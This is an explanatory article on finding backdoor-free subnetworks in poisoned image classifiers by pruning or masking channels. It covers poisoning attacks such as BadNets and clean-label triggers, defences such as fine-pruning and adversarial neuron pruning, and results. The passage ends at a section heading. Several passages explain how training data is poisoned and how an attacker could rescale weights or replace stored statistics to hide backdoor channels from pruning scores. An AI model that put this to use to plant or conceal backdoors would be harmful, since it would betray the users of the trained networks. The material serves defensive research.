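# Backdoor-free subnetworks: removing a neural network's backdoor by pruning or masking

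## What is a backdoor-free subnetwork, and how is one recognised?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a trained neural network give an answer chosen by an attacker when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs. In image classification, the setting for most of this research, the attacker's answer is usually one fixed label, called the target class. Some papers call such a network "trojaned" instead of backdoored. A backdoor-free subnetwork is what remains of a backdoored network after someone switches off some of its internal units and leaves every other weight unchanged. To count as backdoor-free, it must still classify ordinary inputs about as well as before and no longer respond to the trigger as the attacker intended.

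The threat comes mainly from using networks that somebody else trained. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of respondents used third-party weights.

### How poisoned training plants a backdoor

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to corrupt the training data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the attacker takes 5, 10 or 20% of the training images, all from classes other than the target, puts a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes its label to class 0. Training then adjusts the weights as usual to reduce the average error over the whole training set. The square is the only feature the altered images share that predicts their new label, so low error requires weights that classify unmarked images correctly and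 assign marked ones to class 0.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a backdoor can work reliably while barely reducing accuracy on clean images. They first attacked a small network that reads handwritten digits. Their smallest trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They trained a backdoored network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits did not receive the attacker's label. They then attacked a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square as the trigger. The detector labelled 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. A user who checks accuracy on clean images would see nothing wrong. The attack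 also worked on a real stop sign near their office. They stuck a Post-it note on the sign and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Later attacks mostly vary the trigger, and a few names recur throughout the literature:

- BadNets, after the paper, now means any attack that puts a small fixed patch at a fixed place in the image.
- Blended mixes a whole picture, such as a cartoon cat, faintly into the image.
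- WaNet adds nothing to the image and instead bends it slightly, with a smooth warp.
- The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for every image, and the trigger made for one image does not work on another.
- Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct and alters only images that already belong to the target class, so a person who inspects the labels finds no mistake.

WaNet and the input-aware attack require the attacker to control the training procedure as well as the data. Most defences have been tested against easier attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most used simple visible patches as triggers, and that over 73% of the defences were evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

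### Masks and units

The network's d parameters form a list θ. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a mask m as a list of d zeros and ones. The masked network has parameters m ⊙ θ, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A parameter keeps its value if its mask entry is one and becomes zero otherwise.

In that definition, each entry of the mask can switch off a single weight. Most work on backdoors masks larger units. In a convolutional network, the unit is usually a channel, also called a filter, which is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and detects one kind of feature. One mask entry then multiplies all the channel's weights or, with much the same effect, the channel's output. The word "neuron" is ambiguous here because several papers use it for a whole channel. In transformers, a mask can act on attention heads or on embedding dimensions,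 which are the individual coordinates of the vector passed from layer to layer. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) masks embedding dimensions in image transformers.

The pruning fraction is the share of units that a mask switches off. It means little unless the kind of unit and the layers counted are specified. For example, the digit-recognition network in *BadNets* has about 280,000 weights, most of them in a later fully connected layer. Its second convolutional layer has 32 channels of 400 weights each. Switching off 16 of those channels removes half of the layer's channels, a third of the network's channels, and 2.3% of the network's weights. About 131,000 weights in the next layer then receive only zeros as input. If these count as removed too, the share of weights removed is 49%.

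Many methods learn mask entries between zero and one and round them at the end. A method that skips the rounding rescales weights as well as selecting them, so the result is not strictly a subnetwork.

Fine-tuning is a larger departure. Many defences, including fine-pruning, the best-known early one, prune the network and then train what is left on clean examples. This can be a good way to get a safe network, but it makes it harder to tell where the backdoor was. Chen and colleagues object to earlier work on the grounds that if the backdoor disappears after pruning and fine-tuning, nobody can tell which step removed it. The extra training may have overwritten the backdoor in weights that the mask kept. Pruning alone creates no new weight values, so whatever the masked network can do was already present in the backdoored one.

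### The criterion

Whether a mask yields a backdoor-free subnetwork depends on two measurements. Clean accuracy, A, is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate, S, is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. S must exclude images that truly belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, including them would give even a perfect, never-poisoned network an S of 10%.

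A mask m yields a backdoor-free subnetwork if

A(θ) − A(m ⊙ θ) ≤ ε  and  S(m ⊙ θ) ≤ τ,

where ε is the loss of clean accuracy that one is prepared to accept and τ is the highest attack success that still counts as clean. The cost of the mask is its pruning fraction. Among masks that pass, a cheaper one says more about where the backdoor sits.

Both conditions are necessary. A mask of all zeros makes the network give the same output for every image, so attack success is zero unless that output is the target class. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result from fine-pruning several object detectors at pruning thresholds from 10 to 90%. Attack success fell below 50% for three of them once the threshold passed 50, 60 or 70%, but by then they were also failing badly on clean images. The paper attributes the fall to the collapse of the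 detector rather than to removal of the backdoor. The opposite failure, in which both accuracy and the attack survive, is common when people prune networks only to make them smaller.

Papers differ on ε. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) stopped pruning once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%. One widely used benchmark allows a masking method to lose up to a tenth of the original accuracy. A mask that meets the looser limit may well fail the stricter one, so a claim that a mask exists is incomplete without the value of ε.

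### Why τ is not zero

A network that never saw a poisoned image still assigns some triggered images to the target class because it makes mistakes. If it gets 6.3% of images wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels, it assigns about 0.7% of images from other classes to the target. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports similar attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for networks never exposed to the trigger, at 0.77% for a BadNets patch and 0.78% for WaNet, though the rate for Blended was 2.6%. If τ were zero, these networks would count as backdoored.

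The better choice for τ is the rate of a never-poisoned network with the same architecture and training recipe, plus a margin for variation between training runs. Xu and colleagues use a flat limit of 5%, which suits the triggers just listed, but some other triggers push any network towards the target, poisoned or not. For SIG, a clean-label attack that overlays a faint periodic signal, networks trained with only ten poisoned images had rates of up to 21.3%, which the authors attribute to the signal's effect on a clean network. In the extreme case, *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses a perturbation that the attacker computes on another network to push images towards the target. Classifiers trained on clean data sent 41 to 76% of such images to the target, and poisoned ones sent 82 to 97%. A limit of 5% there would require the masked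 network to be far more robust than a never-poisoned one, which is a different goal from removing a backdoor.

The comparison network has to be clean, because even a few poisoned images can raise its attack success rate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the rate was 13.4% with ten Blended images among 50,000 and 5.8% with three. It dropped to the level of a network that had never seen the trigger only when there was a single poisoned image.

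The same control helps with ε. In those experiments, adversarial neuron pruning, a method that learns a mask, reduced the clean accuracy of BadNets-poisoned networks by 6.5 points on average, but it also reduced the accuracy of nearly identical networks without a working backdoor by 2.5 points. So a loss of accuracy after masking does not by itself show that the backdoor and the ordinary task shared units, because the method can cause some of that loss even in a network without a working backdoor.

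### Recovery, and a worked example

Attack success records only whether triggered images go to the target class. It leaves open where they go instead. Recovery accuracy fills this gap: it is the share of triggered images that the repaired network assigns to their true class. Dunnett and colleagues turn it and clean accuracy into two ratios, so that results on easy and hard datasets are easier to compare:

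- accuracy reduction ratio: ARR = 1 − (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before)
- recovery difference ratio: RDR = 1 − (recovery accuracy after / clean accuracy before)

Lower is better for both. An RDR of zero means the repaired network handles triggered images as well as the original network handled clean ones.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes. One class is the target, which leaves 9,000 images to stamp with the trigger. The numbers below are invented.

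| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93% | 91% |
| Triggered images assigned to the target class | 8,910 (99%) | 90 (1%) |
| Triggered images assigned to their true class | 80 (about 1%) | 3,600 (40%) |
| Triggered images assigned to another wrong class | 10 (about 0%) | 5,310 (59%) |

With ε at 4 points and τ at 5%, this mask passes easily. ARR is 1 − 0.91/0.93, or about 0.02, and the attack success rate has dropped from 99% to 1%. But RDR is 1 − 0.40/0.93, or about 0.57, because the network still misclassifies six in ten triggered images. The attacker can no longer choose which label the network outputs, but a sticker on a stop sign would still often make it misread the sign.

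Published results often look like this. Dunnett and colleagues ran fine-pruning with ten clean images per class over many combinations of attack, dataset and architecture, and found a median attack success of 6.0% and a median RDR of 0.56. Their own method, which only masks, reached a median attack success of 5.6% and a median RDR of 0.39 with two images per class.

Recovery also needs to be compared with a never-poisoned model's performance on triggered inputs, since a trigger can hide or distort part of the object. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, the never-poisoned detector was right on 90.0% of clean signs and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, which gives an RDR of about 0.09 even without a backdoor.

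### What the defender has

The researcher in such an experiment can measure everything above because they planted the backdoor. In practice, a defender usually has only the network's weights and a small set of clean, correctly labelled examples, called the clean data budget. Abad and colleagues describe this clean set as a standard assumption in the literature. Its size varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, a budget of two images per class is 20 images, while the common budget of 5% of the training set is 2,500. The defender has no triggered images and does not know the target class, or even whether there is a backdoor.

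The defender can therefore check the first half of the criterion, clean accuracy, but cannot measure attack success. Liu and colleagues' curves showed how much pruning was needed to disable the backdoor, but a defender cannot draw those curves and so cannot find that point. A search based on clean data may miss a good mask that exists in the network, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one.

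Gu and colleagues describe an attacker's ideal design: one network classifies the image, a second detects the trigger, and a final layer outputs the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is detected. A mask could remove the trigger detector from this design without harming performance on the clean task. In practice the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to train a single set of weights to do both jobs, and the parts that do each job need not be separate. Separability is the degree to which one can remove the backdoor by switching off units that the clean task does not need. How separable are the backdoor and the clean task in networks that people have actually trained, and how much can we learn about this from whether a search for a mask succeeds?

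## Which measured properties single out the units to prune?

The simplest way to search for a mask is to score every unit, sort the units by score, and switch off those at one end of the list. Ideally, the score would be the unit's contribution to the attack, but measuring that requires the trigger. Each method therefore uses a substitute based on a claim about how backdoors change the units that carry them.

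### Units that are quiet on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues made the earliest claim by comparing the average output of each channel in the last convolutional layer of their backdoored traffic-sign detector on clean and triggered signs. Three groups of channels fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not affect the others. In their digit networks, some first-layer filters were dedicated to the trigger. They found no such filters in the sign detector, perhaps because stickers on real signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network builds up its trigger detector over several layers.

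To check that these channels mattered, they also multiplied the channels' incoming weights by up to 100 and then retrained the final layers to classify Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% without amplification to 30.8% at the strongest setting, so the channels did carry the attack. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. This would not have happened if the channels had stayed at zero on clean signs, so at least once amplified, they were responding to clean signs too.

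Liu and colleagues built fine-pruning on this observation. Their reasoning is that a network which learns a backdoor without losing clean accuracy must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor occupies units which clean inputs leave dormant. This is the dormant-unit assumption. The score of channel k is its average output on N clean inputs:

a_k = (1/N) Σ_i (output of channel k on clean input i)

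The defender removes channels from the last convolutional layer, lowest score first, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. The defender stops when accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

Pruning in this order goes through roughly three phases. It first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes nothing. It then removes channels that only triggered inputs activate, so attack success drops while clean accuracy holds. Finally it reaches channels that clean inputs use, and the defender stops when accuracy drops. Useless channels and backdoor channels both score near zero because the score measures only how much the clean task uses a channel, not how the channel responds to the trigger. The method therefore has to remove both kinds, which in these experiments meant removing most of the layer.

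Liu and colleagues tested pruning alone, with their 4% limit on lost accuracy, on three attacks:

- In face recognition, a particular pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. Attack success fell from 99% to 0%.
- In speech recognition, a noise pattern made the network hear each spoken digit as the next one up. Attack success fell from 77% to 13%.
- In traffic-sign recognition, a Post-it note made the network choose any wrong type of sign. Attack success fell from 98% to 35%.

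They describe the pruned networks as immune, but under a 5% limit on attack success, only the face network would count as backdoor-free. The traffic-sign figure needs care because that attack has no target class, so its success rate is one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. Even so, the pruned traffic-sign network's 35% is well above the 9% that Gu and colleagues' never-poisoned detector would score.

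With the fine-tuning step added, the three rates were 0%, 2% and 29%. Fine-tuning without pruning gave 0%, 44% and 92%. Liu and colleagues attribute the 44% and 92% to dormant units. If a unit outputs zero on every clean input, training on clean inputs produces no gradient for its weights, so they don't change. The face result fits this explanation less well, because fine-tuning alone removed that backdoor completely, which is surprising if clean faces never activated its units.

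A backdoor need not use dormant units. Liu and colleagues themselves note that a trigger could work by suppressing units that clean inputs activate, or by activating them more strongly than usual, and they built an attack that puts the backdoor and the clean task on the same units. Later measurements also showed overlap in networks not designed to resist pruning. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, plotted average outputs in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, a common image classifier. Channels with high outputs on triggered images tended to have higher outputs on clean images too. The highest average output was 1.71 in the backdoored network and 0.57 in a clean one.

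### Units with unusually high peaks

One early method prunes the channels with the highest peak outputs. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, found that adding a trigger raised the largest output in the last convolutional layer much more than it raised the layer's overall activity. They removed channels whose peak output exceeded a threshold, which they lowered step by step from the highest value seen on clean images. On a German traffic-sign classifier, attack success fell only from 81.6% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Lowering the threshold further reduced attack success to 43.0% but left clean accuracy 5.5 points below its original level.

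A backdoor unit can be both dormant and high-peaking, because it can be nearly silent on clean images and very active on triggered ones. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images and found that backdoor units had much larger outputs on the triggered ones. A defender with only clean images never sees these larger outputs, which makes peak-based pruning difficult. The channels with the highest peaks on clean images may be the ones that contribute most to the network's ordinary task.

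### Units that are highly sensitive to their input

Channel Lipschitzness pruning needs no data. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a trigger changes an image only slightly but changes the network's output a lot. Some channels must amplify this small change, so they should be unusually sensitive to their input.

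The Lipschitz constant makes sensitivity precise. For a function g, it is the smallest L for which

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length, so L is the largest possible ratio of output change to input change. The exact constant of a channel deep in a network is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. Let x′ be the image x with a trigger added, and follow the difference between the two through the network.

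1. The first layer multiplies both images by a matrix W⁽¹⁾ and adds the same bias to each. The biases cancel, so the difference grows by at most σ(W⁽¹⁾), the spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector.
2. The activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. This never moves two numbers further apart, so the bound stays the same.
3. Each later layer multiplies the bound by its own spectral norm.
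4. Channel k in layer l applies only its own weights, w_k, to what it receives.

Multiplying these factors gives

‖F_k(x) − F_k(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) · … · σ(W⁽¹⁾) · ‖x − x′‖

where F_k is the whole computation from the image to the channel's output.

Most modern image networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel after the convolution. After training, it turns a value z into γ(z − m)/s + β, where m and s are a stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. Subtracting two outputs cancels the shifts, so the difference between two values of z is multiplied by γ/s. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the convolution and the normalisation as one linear layer, with weights (γ_k/s_k)·w_k for channel k. A channel with small raw weights can still be highly sensitive if |γ_k/s_k| is large.

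All the channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so comparing them requires only their own weights. An exact calculation for a convolution would use a huge matrix that describes the filter at every position in the image. As a shortcut, the method reshapes the filter itself into a matrix. A 3×3 filter that reads 64 input channels becomes a 64×9 matrix, and its largest singular value is the channel's score, c_k. The method prunes channel k if

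c_k > μ_l + u·s_l

where μ_l and s_l are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in layer l, and u is the only setting to choose. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and u = 5 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. This rule assumes that backdoor channels are a small minority. Whatever the scores are, at most a tenth of a layer's channels can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean.

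To test the idea, the researchers measured how much the trigger changed each channel's output in a network poisoned with BadNets. The score correlated strongly with this change, and most of the channels with exceptionally large changes also had exceptionally high scores. Dunnett and colleagues interpret the same plot less favourably, because most channels react to the trigger at least a little and do not fall into two distinct clusters, so any threshold divides a continuum.

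The results were nevertheless strong for a method that uses only the weights. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, and clean accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The networks were not fine-tuned, so these are masks in the strict sense. Under the limits used earlier, a loss of 4 points of accuracy and an attack success rate of 5%, six of the seven masks on each dataset yield a backdoor-free subnetwork. The exception on both datasets is the input-aware attack, which still succeeded 9.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

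The threshold u is a weak point because a defender cannot tell which value is best for a given network. Zheng and colleagues suggest 3 to 4 as a general choice. For most attacks, lowering u made attack success collapse well before clean accuracy began to fall, which leaves a wide range of safe values. The range was narrowest for the clean-label attack, whose channels seem to stand out less. When only 1% of the training images were poisoned, attack success was still about 10% after pruning. The best u for VGG-16 was about 9, which did not work on the other architectures.

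The bound may also be loose because it assumes that every layer stretches the trigger's effect as much as possible, whereas a real trigger produces one particular change. *BAN* (2024) adds that the method does not work out how a single channel's constant relates to the constant of the whole network, which is the subject of the theory.

Research on weight size partly supports the method. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters of equal importance to the clean task. They attribute this to the extra weights that the backdoor needs. But under DFST and LIRA, two attacks that are more advanced, some backdoor filters had small weights and looked like filters that do nothing. A score based on weight size would probably miss those filters unless batch normalisation scaled them up.

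### Units with a two-peaked distribution

Also in 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked at how a channel's values spread out over many images. For each image they took the channel's largest value before the ReLU, because the ReLU would cut off everything below zero. In an ordinary channel these values roughly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and adding the trigger hardly changes it. In a backdoor channel, clean and triggered images form two separate bell curves. If a share ρ of the training images is poisoned, the paper assumes that the values over the whole training set follow the mixture

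(1 − ρ)·N(μ, σ²) + ρ·N(μ̂, σ̂²)

where N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The two means are far apart in backdoor channels and nearly equal in all others.

The paper derives two scores from this, and they require very different data. Entropy-based pruning requires the poisoned training set, but not knowledge of which images are poisoned. It uses differential entropy, −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so after every channel is rescaled to unit variance, a two-peaked channel should have lower entropy than the rest. For example, if a channel's clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the trigger adds 10, and 10% of the images are poisoned, the rescaled mixture has an entropy of about 0.59, compared with 1.42 for a Gaussian. The method prunes channels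 whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below their layer's mean.

The usual defender has no poisoned images and so cannot see the second peak. Pruning by batch-normalisation statistics looks for a trace of it in the stored mean and variance of each channel. The network recorded these during training, over clean and poisoned images together. The defender computes the same two numbers on clean images alone and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two Gaussians is

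D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½

Here μ and σ are computed from the clean images, and μ̃ and σ̃ are the stored values. D is zero when the two pairs agree. The method prunes channels whose D is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean D, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Tiny ImageNet.

If the stored statistics described the invented channel above, the mean would be 1 instead of 0, the variance would be 10 instead of 1, and D would be about 0.75. The signal weakens as the attacker poisons fewer images, and with 1% poisoned, D would be only about 0.10. A small trigger may weaken it further, because the stored statistics average over every position in the image, not just the one with the largest value.

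On CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, this second method left attack success between 0.6% and 7.0% across seven attacks, and clean accuracy never fell by more than one point. Ten clean images were enough against BadNets, Blended and the clean-label attack. The hardest case was Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. On Tiny ImageNet, its success rate fell from 80.6% to 23.8% after pruning by stored statistics and to 17.1% after entropy-based pruning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two peaks lie closer together in Refool, and they state that their methods work only when the mixture assumption holds. Dunnett and colleagues note that the paper shows the biased statistics for just one channel, which is limited evidence that backdoor channels stand out in every layer. Pruning by stored statistics also requires a network with batch normalisation.

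### Three claims about how a backdoor is stored

The two 2022 papers tested the methods on mostly the same CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in per cent. The fine-pruning results include its fine-tuning step, and the table gives both figures where the two papers report different ones for this method.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | Peak output | Lipschitzness | Entropy | Stored statistics |
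|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Blended | 3.2 / 90.9 | 99.8 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Clean-label | 93.2 / 99.4 | 98.8 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| WaNet | 1.0 | 99.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Input-aware | 21.3 / 16.1 | 88.5 | 9.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

These results are dated and come from the group that proposed the three methods on the right. The two fine-pruning figures for Blended differ even though they appear to be for the same backdoored network, so the older methods' scores depend heavily on how they are run. In a much larger later benchmark, Dunnett and colleagues found that most newer defences did not improve substantially on two early ones.

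Even so, the clean-label row is hard to reconcile with dormancy as a general rule. Removing quiet channels and then fine-tuning left that attack almost intact, while removing channels chosen by other scores nearly eliminated it. A mask could therefore remove most of the backdoor, but dormancy did not identify the right channels. In the input-aware row, the stored statistics led to a much better mask than the weights did, which suggests a similar gap between distribution and sensitivity.

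The three properties can single out different units because they describe different things. Dormancy describes a unit's output on clean inputs. Sensitivity is the largest change that the unit's weights would allow, whether or not any real image produces it. A two-peaked distribution reflects a gap between the unit's outputs on clean and triggered inputs. Suppose a channel has an average output of 5 on clean images and the trigger raises it to 20. The channel's distribution has two peaks, but fine-pruning would keep it until late because it is not dormant. If the trigger instead lowers the output from 5 to 0, the distribution may again have two peaks, and the channel is still not dormant. Another channel might be silent on clean images and respond only weakly to the trigger, with large weights in the next layer amplifying the response. Fine-pruning would remove this channel early, but a sensitivity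 test could miss it because its own weights could look normal.

Two of the scores can also change when the network's weights change but its function doesn't. In a plain ReLU network, halving a channel's output and doubling the next layer's weights on it halves the channel's Lipschitz score without changing the network's output. Similarly, an attacker can replace the stored mean and variance with clean values and adjust γ and β to compensate. The same channels would still carry the backdoor and the same mask would still remove it, but those channels might no longer stand out on these scores.

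## How can a mask be learned from clean data alone?

A defender can also skip the scores and train the mask itself. Every entry starts at one, and gradient descent adjusts the entries to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the masked network does on the available examples. The defender no longer has to guess what a backdoor unit looks like. But the loss has to fall when the backdoor disappears, and the defender can't compute such a loss without triggered images, which they don't have.

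The obvious loss uses only clean examples:

min over m of L(m ⊙ θ)

where L is the average loss on those examples. Suppose that two masks leave every clean prediction unchanged and that only one of them removes the backdoor. Their losses are equal, so nothing in the search favours the better one. The starting point makes matters worse. As in fine-tuning, a backdoor unit that is silent on clean images gets no gradient, so its entry stays at one. If the unit also helps to classify clean images, turning it down raises the loss. A penalty on the number of units kept would break the tie, but it would remove whatever the clean images do not need, which brings back the dormant-unit assumption.

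Two groups trained masks on clean loss alone and found, as expected, that the backdoor survived. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, tested a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. Attack success stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask value came near zero. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, tested five attacks using 500 clean images. Attack success stayed above 90% in every case, and clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of its original level.

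The mask values in the first experiment gave a little information about which neurons carried the backdoor. When Wu and Wang pruned more than 5% of the neurons, lowest values first, attack success became low, but clean accuracy also dropped sharply. The backdoor neurons had some of the lowest values, but so did neurons that the network needed for clean accuracy. To separate the two groups, the loss needs a second term that takes the place of the missing trigger.

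### Perturbing the neurons

Wu and Wang's method, adversarial neuron pruning, gets this second term by disturbing the network instead of its input. Take a neuron with weights w and bias b that receives the previous layer's outputs v. (In a convolutional network, their "neuron" is a channel.) It normally outputs ReLU(w·v + b). The perturbed neuron outputs

ReLU((1 + δ)·w·v + (1 + ξ)·b)

where δ and ξ are small numbers between −ε and ε. They are relative changes, so δ = 0.1 makes all the neuron's weights 10% larger. Each neuron has one δ and one ξ. Gradient ascent sets them for all neurons at once, so as to make the loss on clean images as large as possible.

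Such a change can switch on a silent neuron. Suppose that on some clean image w·v is −1 and b is 0.5. The sum is −0.5, so the neuron outputs zero. With δ = −0.4 and ξ = 0.4, the sum becomes −0.6 + 0.7 = 0.1, and the neuron fires even though the image has no trigger. But if w·v and b are both negative, no relative change below 100% can make their sum positive, so the neuron stays silent unless perturbations in earlier layers change its input.

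Wu and Wang tried this on three CIFAR-10 networks: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor. For the same ε, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. They misclassified most of those images as the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. The clean network's errors favoured a different class much less strongly.

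BadNets poisoning moves images into the target class, which here left it with 7,250 training images against 4,750 for each other class. This imbalance alone might make a network favour the target class when perturbed. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, using extra genuine images of the target class. Under perturbation, its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted the target class far less often than the BadNets network did. A network backdoored with SIG, which does not change the class sizes, still favoured the target class when perturbed.

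The method looks for a mask under which the network classifies clean images well and keeps doing so when its neurons are perturbed:

min over m of [ α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here w and b stand for all the network's weights and biases, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's entry. The first term is the clean loss, and the second is the clean loss under the worst perturbation within the budget ε. The coefficient α balances the two terms, and α = 1 gives the clean-only search that failed above.

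Lowering a mask entry limits how strongly a perturbation can drive the neuron, because the neuron's weights are multiplied by m + δ. With ε = 0.4, a perturbation can scale the weights of an unmasked neuron to anything between 0.6 and 1.4 times their value. If the mask entry is zero, the range is −0.4 to 0.4. If the neuron is needed for clean images, lowering its entry increases the first term, which discourages masking it.

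Searching over masks of zeros and ones would take too long, because ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons and each could be on or off. Wu and Wang let the entries take any value from 0 to 1 and repeat these steps 2,000 times:

1. Draw a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Move it one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
3. Update the mask by one gradient step on the whole objective, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1.

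At the end, every mask entry below 0.2 becomes zero and every other entry becomes one, so the result is a true subnetwork.

With batch normalisation, multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4 has no effect, because the normalisation divides by a standard deviation that is also 1.4 times larger. Wu and Wang therefore perturb and mask the normalisation's own scale γ and shift β. Xu and colleagues point out that the reference code masks only the scale, so a pruned channel still outputs its shift. This matters little for the backdoor, because the shift is the same for every image and cannot signal a trigger.

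### Results of adversarial neuron pruning

The main test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs. In the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack, the trigger changes the prediction for each class to the next class instead of to a single target.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
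|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| Blended | 94.8 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 | 0.9 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 94.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 0.9 |
| Clean-label | 93.8 | 92.7 | 99.9 | 4.0 |
| SIG | 93.6 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 0.3 |

On average, attack success fell by 96.44 points and clean accuracy by 1.47. All six rows meet the 4-point and 5% limits used earlier. Fine-pruning in the same test reduced attack success by 76.33 points and accuracy by 2.00, even though it also retrains the weights. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced attack success by 94.55 points, but it also lowered accuracy by 7.04.

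The perturbations are why this method succeeded where the clean-only search failed. With them, a group of mask values dropped to zero and attack success fell sharply during the optimisation. After only 20 of the 2,000 iterations, pruning the 4% of neurons with the lowest mask values cut the BadNets attack's success rate to 6.3%, though clean accuracy was then 86.7%.

Using fewer clean images mainly reduced clean accuracy. With 50 images, average attack success was still at most 5.7% for each of the six attacks, but clean accuracy fell by 4.1 to 8.4 points, exceeding the 4-point limit in every case. With 5,000 images, clean accuracy fell by less than a point.

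Backdoor neurons are not the only ones sensitive to perturbation, and this caused a problem in one of Wu and Wang's tests. Against the Blended attack, with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.4, one step of gradient ascent per iteration left attack success at 0.5%. Ten steps, which find a more damaging perturbation, left it at 31.3%, even though the method pruned more neurons. Wu and Wang explain that a strong enough perturbation makes too many neurons look suspicious. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.1, one step left attack success at 65.2%, while ten steps left it at 0.9%. The method therefore needs a perturbation strong enough to activate the backdoor without disrupting the rest of the network.

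A defender has to choose these settings without seeing attack success. Wu and Wang found fairly wide safe ranges against BadNets (α from 0.1 to 0.6, ε from 0.2 to 0.7) and suggest that the defender plant a known attack and tune on it. Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked on all four architectures they tried, although MobileNet-V2 needed a smaller ε. The threshold is harder to choose than these results suggest. Xu and colleagues note that a widely used benchmark sets it using attack success on the test set. When they replaced this with a rule that a defender could follow, the method's average accuracy loss on networks without a working BadNets backdoor rose from 2.5 points to 6.4.

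### Reconstructing a trigger-like pattern

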